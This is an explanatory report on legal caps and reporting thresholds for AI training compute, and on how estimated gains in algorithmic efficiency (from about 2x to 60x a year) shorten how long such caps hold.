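# How better algorithms loosen limits on AI training compute, and proposals to restrict efficiency research

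## What a compute cap limits and why better algorithms loosen it

A compute cap is a legal limit on how many arithmetic operations anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Two draft treaties propose a global cap. Several laws already use similar thresholds for the milder purpose of deciding which developers must report to the authorities or the public.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in one training run, from start to finish. Each FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. During the run, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text or other data while a program adjusts its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its answers. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*,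 give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which both draft treaties set their ban, would take about 5,300 of these chips a week at that speed.

### Why the drafters count compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that caps training compute. The drafters are worried about capability, meaning what a finished model can do, and acknowledge that they would rather cap it directly. They cap compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. Testing the model after training is too late for a treaty of this sort, since by then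 the dangerous model already exists and could be stolen.

Training compute is known earlier, because a developer can calculate the total in advance from the model's size and the amount of data. It has good reason to do so, since it must book and pay for the chips. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can check the figure, because a cloud company that rents out chips knows roughly how much work they did without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. Compute is also hard to game, since using less of it with a given set of methods produces a weaker model. By contrast, a developer can often lower a model's score on a dangerous-capability test without giving up much.

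Compute is still not a good measure of danger. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss (a model's average error in predicting text), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but they consider each correlation imperfect. The first is the strongest. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training. But loss doesn't measure what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which includes writing code and solving science problems. A developer may therefore forecast a model's loss quite well without knowing whether the model will be able to break into a bank's network.

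### Bans and reporting thresholds

Two draft treaties would make training runs above 10^24 FLOP illegal. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states prohibit the development, possession and use of any system above that threshold, civilian or military. Scher and colleagues set their ban at the same level.

The laws now in force use compute thresholds to impose duties on developers rather than to cap training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer may continue but has extra duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and mainly requires disclosure (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York also uses 10^26 (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026).

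| Training compute | Rule | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Danger Threshold, draft by Miotti | Regulation: developers must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and risk assessments |
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitored Threshold, draft by Scher and colleagues | Advance report with code and data; US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run |
| 10^23 FLOP | Strict Post-training Threshold, same draft | Ban on further training of existing models beyond this amount |
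| 10^24 FLOP | Strict Threshold, same draft; Moratorium Threshold, draft by Miotti | Ban |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, in force | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, work to reduce systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53, in force | A public transparency report for each new model and reports of serious incidents; developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework |

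Both treaties would ban training runs well below the size that triggers paperwork in the EU or California. A company can train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP today without reaching the EU's threshold, let alone California's, but the same run would violate either treaty. Many existing models used more compute than the treaties would allow. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives about 30 above 10^25, the first of them GPT-4. The limit was set low partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms.

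A badly set compute threshold also does less harm in a reporting rule than in a ban. If a strong model falls below the threshold, a reporting rule leaves the regulator without some information, while a ban permits a model it was meant to prevent. For this reason, Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter and rely on tests of the model itself to decide which safeguards its developer needs. A ban also gives developers a stronger motive to do the research that makes a compute limit less effective. A developer who wants a stronger model under SB 53 can run a bigger training job and file the reports, but a ban rules out the bigger job and leaves better methods as the main option.

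California may soon go beyond requiring reports. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) sets out recommendations for mandatory standards, a power to order emergency shutdowns and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

Drafters must also decide which operations count towards the total. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The EU's recitals also include the compute that a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting pretraining alone because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent, but that argument is weaker now that reinforcement learning is a serious stage of training. Scher and colleagues count any process that adjusts a model's parameters.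 They add the separate limit of 10^23 operations for models that predate the agreement because many such models' parameters are already public and nobody can recall them.

Two ways around a compute cap don't require better algorithms. A developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation), which gives it abilities that came from someone else's compute. A developer can also use a number format that the cap's legal definition doesn't cover. Miotti's definition, for example, names only 32-bit operations, so read literally it excludes 16-bit arithmetic.

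### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in training methods, model designs or data that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the relation between compute and results as

p = f(b)

where b is the compute budget in operations, p is the performance it buys (accuracy, say) and f stands for the state of the algorithms. Better algorithms raise f, so next year the same b buys a higher p. A compute cap puts a ceiling on b and does nothing to f.

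To put a number on the change in f, one asks how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach the new result. Divide that by the compute actually spent and the answer is the efficiency gain. Turned around, this gives the relation on which most of the argument about caps depends:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since the base year

Suppose training methods become three times as efficient, which is roughly one year's progress at the historical rate Scher and colleagues use. A run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP can then do what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP in the base year. That is about how much compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues give as an example of a model near the state of the art in August 2025. If DeepSeek-V3's methods are the base, a threefold gain would let a developer match that model without exceeding the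 cap. After a tenfold gain, a run at the cap would be equivalent to 10^25 FLOP in the base year, and after a hundredfold gain, to 10^26.

The formula simplifies by treating the gain as a single number, when some methods help large runs a great deal and small ones hardly at all. It also leaves out what people do with a model after training. Miotti's draft mentions new prompting techniques (better ways of instructing a finished model) as one reason dangerous systems will need less compute over time, and a count of training FLOP does not measure the effect of those techniques.

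Something like this drift is already visible at the top of the scale. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the disclosure. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to algorithms and warned that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss strong models. Anthropic had supported that threshold as a starting point when California was debating SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25.

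### How a method saves compute

The same amount of arithmetic can produce a better model, most clearly when developers better balance the model's size against the amount of text it learns from. As a rule of thumb, training compute is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training data. A model with a quarter of the parameters, trained on four times as much text, therefore uses the same total FLOP.

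Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind made that trade in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters, compared with 280 billion in the company's earlier model Gopher, and was trained on more than four times as much text with the same compute budget. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. Each parameter added computation to every training step, but there was too little text to make good use of them all. An inspector who monitored only the chips would have measured the same amount of compute for both training runs.

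Developers can make a gain of this kind only once. After they have found the right balance, further progress has to come from other improvements, which can be much larger. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues take from Ho and colleagues (2024). Scher and colleagues count that as about two years of ordinary progress. Regulators get some warning that a cap is loosening when gains are steady, but they might get almost none before a jump of this size.

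### More actors, and stronger models at the cap

An efficiency gain has two effects, which cause different problems for a cap. Pilz and colleagues call them the access effect and the performance effect. They borrow the distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to training data.

The access effect is that an existing capability gets cheaper, so more people can obtain it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Cheaper chips account for part of that fall and better algorithms for the rest. Under a cap measured in FLOP, cheaper chips only let more actors afford to train up to the cap, while better algorithms also increase the capability they can reach within it.

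That second result is called the performance effect, in which the same amount of compute now produces a capability that it could not produce before. With the threefold gain from the example above, a small laboratory needs 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP to reach a capability that used to take 10^24 FLOP, and a developer training at the cap can reach one that used to take 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Pilz and colleagues argue that without a cap, the biggest spenders keep their lead even as capabilities spread, because they benefit from the same improvements as small laboratories. Dangerous capabilities should then appear first at a few large companies, giving governments some time to prepare before others catch up. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would remove much of that lead. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at about $7 million in 2024, which implies roughly $700,000 for a run at the cap,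 excluding staff and experiments. Many organisations could afford that. Large companies would still employ more researchers and keep some of their methods secret, but they could no longer stay ahead by outspending everyone on the final training run. The first group to reach a new capability might therefore be one that no regulator was monitoring.

Lowering the cap is the natural response to the performance effect, but the access effect makes this harder because more machines can do the smaller runs that would then be forbidden. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, a run of 10^22 FLOP can produce a model as capable as one that previously took 10^24. The MIRI draft requires no report for runs below 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, can do 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. Their draft allows anyone to own that many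 without monitoring.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, backslashN (2026) called the figures in Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out in reply that McCandlish had spoken of most of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Even 10^25 FLOP would take those 16 chips about 20 years, so how soon such small clusters could train dangerous models depends a good deal on how fast the efficiency gain is growing.

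## Measuring how fast training becomes more efficient

Researchers can't observe the efficiency gain directly, so they have to infer it from existing models or from models they train themselves. For each model, they need to know the training compute, capability and release date. Companies often keep the compute secret. Capability is hard to track over long periods because most benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) stop being informative within a year or two, once strong models get nearly everything right.

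The main estimates of how fast language model training becomes more efficient range from about 2x to 60x a year. A rate of 3x means a developer needs a third as much compute as the year before to get the same result. Some of the spread is noise, but much of it exists because researchers measure different things and call them all algorithmic progress.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

Suppose one company trains a record-breaking model with 10^25 FLOP, and a year later a second company matches its performance with 10^24. The compute needed for that capability has fallen tenfold. This is catch-up progress, and anyone with decent compute estimates can observe it.

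The second company had help, though. It knew the capability was achievable, and it may have read about the first company's methods or trained on the first model's answers. A developer trying to build something stronger than any existing model gets much less such help.

Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods improve the best models, leaving aside the contribution of bigger training runs. It is harder to measure because it depends on how well old methods would have performed with far more compute. Nobody in 2012 used 10^25 FLOP to train a 2012 design, for example. Researchers usually estimate the result by training a series of smaller models with the old methods, plotting their results against compute and extending the curve.

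### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

The historical baseline of about 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for more than 400 language models and used the 231 with enough information, which were published between 2012 and 2023. Each model was tested on how well it predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection.

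Their starting point was a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learned from:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the error that no model could avoid, since text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra error from having too small a model, and the third is the extra error from having too little text. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Ho and colleagues then let both kinds of extra error shrink over time:

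L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−r × t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−s × t)

where t is the number of years since a reference date, and r and s are the yearly rates at which the two errors shrink. In words, a model of the same size trained on the same amount of text does better if its designers built it later, and the improvement compounds at a steady rate.

Better methods make a model perform as if it had twice as many parameters (N) after α × ln 2 / r years, and as if it had been trained on twice as much text (D) after β × ln 2 / s years. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two doubling rates add. If better methods were equivalent to doubling parameters every 24 months and text every 12 months, they would be equivalent to doubling compute every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

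Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x. They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a similar middle value of 7.8 months but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) reports that a later recalculation with updated data also widened the range, to between 1.5x and 64x a year. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, wrote that review for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

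At the central rate, pretraining would have become about 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023. The compute used in large training runs grew about a millionfold over the same period, so the 2024 paper attributes more of the improvement to compute than to algorithms. Kaplan, however, says that algorithmic progress has contributed most of the growth in capability in more recent years.

The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000. Algorithms and compute also improved together, so their effects are hard to separate in the data. And the formula assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, which is plainly false. Ho concedes in his review that this could be a serious problem. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that it could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might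 be as much as nine times slower.

The method also leaves out everything after pretraining. That was reasonable for models up to 2023, but it makes the 3x figure a poor guide to models that get much of their ability from reinforcement learning.

### Removing innovations one at a time

If pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient, it should be possible to identify the inventions responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component with its older equivalent, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. They repeated this for the main components that researchers had improved, including the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the method of representing word order.

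Most of the changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the move to the transformer, they made training 7.9 times more efficient at this small scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap, and multiplying published gains together gives too high a total. Gundlach and colleagues reached only about 76x even after including other papers' generous estimates for things they couldn't test, such as better data. That left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

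Their explanation is that some improvements save far more compute in large runs than in small ones. To test this, they trained models of various sizes using two designs, the transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which was the standard design for language models before the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. To reach a fairly high loss, which small models can manage, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much.

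In the fitted curves, ten times more compute cut the transformer's avoidable loss by about 19 percent and the LSTM's by about 14 percent. The difference compounds, so by these fits the transformer's advantage almost doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A transformer without the later refinements improved at nearly the same rate as the modern one, so those refinements save about the same proportion of compute at every size.

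The gain from rebalancing model size and the amount of training text, the change behind Chinchilla, also depends on scale. The older rule for dividing compute between the two was nearly right for small models, but its error grew with model size.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a 352x gain, the rebalancing for 3.7x and everything else for 2.6x. Together, these multiply to about 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x a year. Because the gains multiply, the researchers measure each one's share on a logarithmic scale. The switch to transformers makes up 72 percent of the total, and the switch and the rebalancing together make up 88 percent.

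These figures come from the paper's revised version, from autumn 2026. The first version gave a total above 20,000x at a larger budget of 10^23 FLOP, and readers will still come across that number.

The estimate extrapolates far beyond the scaling experiments. Their largest models had 29 million parameters, and the runs ended at around 10^18 FLOP, about four orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budget. If the difference between the two slopes is off by 25 percent in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with more careful tuning, since few researchers have tried to scale them. I think the evidence that gains depend on scale is much stronger than the evidence for the 3,360x figure.

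Scale dependence also makes any yearly rate depend on the algorithm used as the baseline. One example is a series of ever-larger modern transformers that all use mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the model for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year without any new inventions, because the training runs are getting bigger. The same models' advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about 2x.

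This is the most important measurement result for a compute cap. If past gains came largely from a few inventions that helped more as runs grew, a cap that stops runs from growing would also stop the gains from those inventions from growing. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulatory limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Developers restricted to small runs might also miss an invention that helps only large ones.

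How much scale dependence inflates the other estimates is disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) calls the eight-month halving time mostly an artifact of the method. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have brought perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. One commenter replied that the 2024 data contain many transformers of different sizes and dates, so the fit should in principle be able to separate the effect of time from that of compute, though with a lot of noise. Another listed 15 newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, including the Muon optimizer, which may save a factor of two on its own. One member of that team answered that their paper stops in 2023 on purpose, because it aims to explain the earlier estimate for that period.

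Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that the size of the distortion depends on how often one measures progress. Comparing today's models with LSTMs includes the effect of a decade of growth in compute, while comparing a company's new methods with those from a few months ago, at its current scale, includes hardly any. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress the second way, which would mean their internal figures are only slightly inflated, but the companies haven't published the data needed to check this.

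### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks come closer than loss to measuring what a model can do, but each covers only a narrow range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by linking 38 of them. Their data consist of 1,324 scores from 179 models. Because many models took several of the same tests, a statistical fit can place all the models and all the tests on one scale, much as an examiner might compare two classes that sat different papers with some questions in common. The formula is

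score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

Getting from there to algorithmic progress takes a second formula:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe within each of its Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The average k was 0.168. They then used this value to calculate b for every other model whose compute they knew. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168),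 or about 6, each year.

The range is wide, from 1x (no progress) to 50x. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which was estimated from just twelve models. Using only the Llama 2 family would give a rate of 4x, and using only the Llama 3.1 family would give 20x. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no good reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9x.

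This method comes closer than the others to measuring frontier progress. The researchers excluded models known to be distilled, because part of their ability comes from another model's training compute. They also calculated that better methods would add about 0.3 points of capability a year if compute stayed fixed. The best models were improving by 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On these figures, better methods alone would have produced a little over half of the improvement.

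That calculation assumes that k is constant, so a new method helps small and large runs in the same proportion. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments are evidence against this assumption. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that the rate could differ between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, but they had too little data to check.

### Drawing a line through the most efficient models

The highest of the four estimates uses the simplest method. It comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who is also the first author of MIRI's draft treaty. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each level of capability, he identified the models that had reached it with less compute than any before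 them. A line through those models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell.

The median slope across capability levels was 16x a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels Scher trusted most was 57x, which he rounds to 60x. Unlike the 2025 benchmark study, this estimate deliberately includes distilled models, because developers who are catching up will use whatever help they can get. After considering other research, Scher estimated 20x for the following year, up from his previous estimate of about 3x, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2x and 200x.

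Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show that such rates do occur. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and did better on the tests. For this one pair, that is an efficiency gain of about 40x a year.

The method's weakness is that it fits each line to very few models, between two and eight. The slopes for single capability levels ranged from 2x to about 30,000x a year. Two models released close together can badly distort an estimate. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year. Efficiency did not improve that fast, and the gap arose because Grok 4 used a lot of compute for what it could do.

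One critic objected to the whole estimate, arguing that the developers of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had made up for mediocre methods with enormous amounts of compute, so any later model that matched them would look like a breakthrough in efficiency. When Scher reran the analysis without either model, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic then withdrew the claim that these two models drove the result.

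The critic still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so much with choices that shouldn't matter. It may also overstate progress, because developers increasingly train models to do well on the benchmarks in the index, and test questions leak into training data over time. But it could also understate progress, because many leading models are left out when only their developers know how much compute they used, and any efficient models among them can't lower the line.

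By the end, Scher and the critic had fairly close forecasts of how much the compute needed for one particular capability level would fall over the next year. Scher's central estimate was 20x, and the critic's was about 13x. Both thought 3x was too low for catch-up progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried nearly the same approach in an appendix and found a median of about 10x, with results from 2x to 400x. They considered it less reliable than their main method. Scher replied that their main method is hardly more reliable, since it relies on twelve Llama models. He has a point, as neither dataset can support a precise figure.

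### Why the figures differ

Much of the difference between 3x and the higher figures comes from what happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's published data. GPT-4o and the later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of that gain. A method based on pretraining loss would show almost no progress between the two models.

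o3 is a reasoning model, which means that it works through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI's review puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10x in training compute on some science and mathematics tests. Part of this is a shift in costs, since such a model needs less training for a given score but more computation every time someone uses it. Scher measured reasoning models at their highest effort without counting that extra computation. His critic thought this made progress look too fast, and for a study of total costs that would be right. But a compute cap counts only the FLOP spent on training, so for judging a cap Scher's choice is the appropriate one.

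Better training data explains another part. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with different combinations of open training recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44x in six years, or 1.9x a year. Like Gundlach and colleagues, they worked at a small scale and looked only at pretraining. They also had no access to the private data that companies spend billions of dollars on.

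Byrnes reaches a similar split in a rough check on a single case. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. Seven years later the nanochat programme could match GPT-2 for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6x, better learning algorithms 5x, better use of the chips 2.5x and better data 8x. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, so the gain that matters for a compute cap would be 40x in seven years, or about 1.7x a year.

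Distillation can save much more training compute than ordinary improvements in data. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the ability of the language model BERT with about 3 percent of its training compute. Catch-up estimates include gains from distillation, while the main estimate in the 2025 benchmark study is meant to exclude them.

Ho weighed most of this evidence in his February 2026 review and estimated that training efficiency improves about 10x a year across all stages combined, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. He is not very confident in this estimate. Six years at 10x would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which he finds hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. He suspects that better data and scale dependence account for most of the difference. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject,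 included no newer overall estimate in late November 2026.

Progress may have sped up since the periods these rates cover. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Neither trend separates the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs, so neither gives a new rate of algorithmic progress, but both are a reason to treat the 2012–2023 baseline as out of date.

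### Which figure to use for a cap

| Question | Best available estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does it get cheaper to match a model that already exists? | 20x a year (MIRI); measured slopes of 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x |
| How fast do better methods improve the strongest models? | 6x a year (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 1x to 50x |
| What single rate covers all stages of training? | 10x a year (Epoch AI) | 2x to 50x |
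| How fast did pretraining alone improve while runs were growing? | About 3x a year (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| How fast does pretraining improve for someone who only ever does small runs? | About 1.9x a year at 10^19 FLOP (from Patel and Han's figures) | Not given |

A regulator needs the catch-up rate to estimate how soon a small laboratory could reproduce today's models. The same rate applies to the treaties' lower thresholds, below which nobody has to report anything.

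The appropriate rate for estimating the strength of models trained right at the cap changes over time. Many existing models already exceed the cap in both draft treaties, so a developer at the cap is at first also catching up. It can study methods that are known to work and train on the answers of stronger models, including those whose parameters are public. The catch-up rate is the safer assumption for this period, even though it was measured in years when developers could keep learning from new, larger models.

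Once a model trained at the cap is as good as the best model from before the treaty, developers have no stronger model to distill from. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability, but as Ho notes, it doesn't by itself produce a higher one. From then on the frontier rate applies, and it could be lower than 6x, because some past progress came from ever-larger training runs, and the cap would stop runs from growing.

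## Working out how long a cap holds

A compute cap holds for a limited time, which depends on how far the cap is below the compute used to train the strongest existing models and on how fast training efficiency improves.

Suppose a treaty limits each training run to C operations. On the day states sign it, a developer already has a model that took G times as much compute. Suppose also that better methods make training r times more efficient every year. After t years, a run at the cap has an effective compute of C × r^t, so it matches the older and larger run when

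C × r^t = G × C

C cancels, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the holding time T in years:

T = ln G / ln r

For a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a model trained with 10^26, G is 100. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6 and that of 3 is about 1.1, so at 3x a year the cap holds for 4.2 years.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until a 10^24 run matches a 10^25 run | Until it matches 10^26 | Until it matches 10^27 |
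|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6x | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16x | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60x | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The 3x rate is the historical one for pretraining, 6x comes from the benchmark study of the strongest models, and 16x and 60x are MIRI's measured rates for catching up with existing models. The catch-up rates, in the two lower rows, are the safer guide because developers could try to match any model that exists when the agreement is signed. MIRI's central forecast of 20x gives 1.5 years for a 10^26 run. Its full range of 2x to 200x gives 6.6 years to about 10 months.

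Errors in G matter less. If the larger run used three times as much compute as believed, the cap holds for one more year if algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, and for about four more months if it improves 20x a year.

A cap still limits how capable models can be after its holding time ends, because a developer free of the cap could use the same new methods in a run of 10^26 FLOP and get a much stronger model. But by then, developers can stay under the cap and still reach the capabilities that worried the drafters when they set it.

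### What the formula assumes

The formula treats r as constant, but the rate could well change after signing. A regulator who expects this can multiply the yearly gains together until the product reaches G. Suppose developers gain 20x in the first year, largely by copying what stronger models already do, and 6x a year after that because the cap leaves them few new models to copy. After the first year they need another factor of 5 to reach G, which takes 0.9 years at 6x, so the cap holds for 1.9 years in total.

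G is also harder to establish than it looks, because the strongest model on the day of signature may be unreleased. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic had three such models between August and November 2026. The newest scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

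Another assumption is that the larger run used the best methods of its day. If its methods were a year out of date, a capped run would catch up one year sooner, whatever the value of r, because dividing G by r subtracts 1 from T.

Finally, r is an average over many abilities. A developer that wants only one dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, can concentrate its training data on it and may achieve it earlier.

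### Clusters too small to monitor

The same arithmetic applies to hardware that nobody monitors. The MIRI draft lets anyone own 16 H100 chips without monitoring. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, counts one H100 as about 1,000 trillion operations per second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of that. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, which gives

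16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is a fifth of the treaty's cap, so G is 5 for a run that took 10^24 FLOP at signature. The owner of those chips can match that run with methods from about 1.5 years after signature if efficiency improves 3x a year, or from about seven months after if it improves 16x a year. For a 10^26 FLOP run, G is 500, and the wait is 5.7 years at 3x or 2.2 years at 16x.

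The run takes another year on top of that, so at 3x a year the finished model would arrive about 2.5 years after signature. A much longer run would be a mistake, because the developer would be stuck with old methods while better ones appeared. If the methods stay fixed during a run, the best length for a given finishing date is 1 / ln r years, where r is the yearly efficiency multiplier. That is 11 months at 3x and 4 months at 20x.

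A year-long run on 16 H100s, the most the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, would still be illegal without the inspectors' approval. At 40 percent use, it would pass the draft's Monitored Threshold after 18 days. But better algorithms would make the violation harder for inspectors to notice, because a developer would need fewer chips. When the agreement is signed, matching a 10^24 FLOP run within a year would take about 80 H100s, five times the unmonitored limit. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, it would take only 16 a year and a half later.

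Developers also have a slower, legal route, because a run just under the reporting threshold needs no report. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, such a run will match what 10^24 FLOP could do when the agreement was signed after 4.2 years. At the rate in MIRI's central forecast, this would take 1.5 years.

### The disclosure about Claude's training compute

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning, and that many took considerably less. This provides a partial check on the reasoning above.

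机器之心 reports a stronger claim by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. He thinks that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California and New York, even if it didn't limit the pace of its own research.

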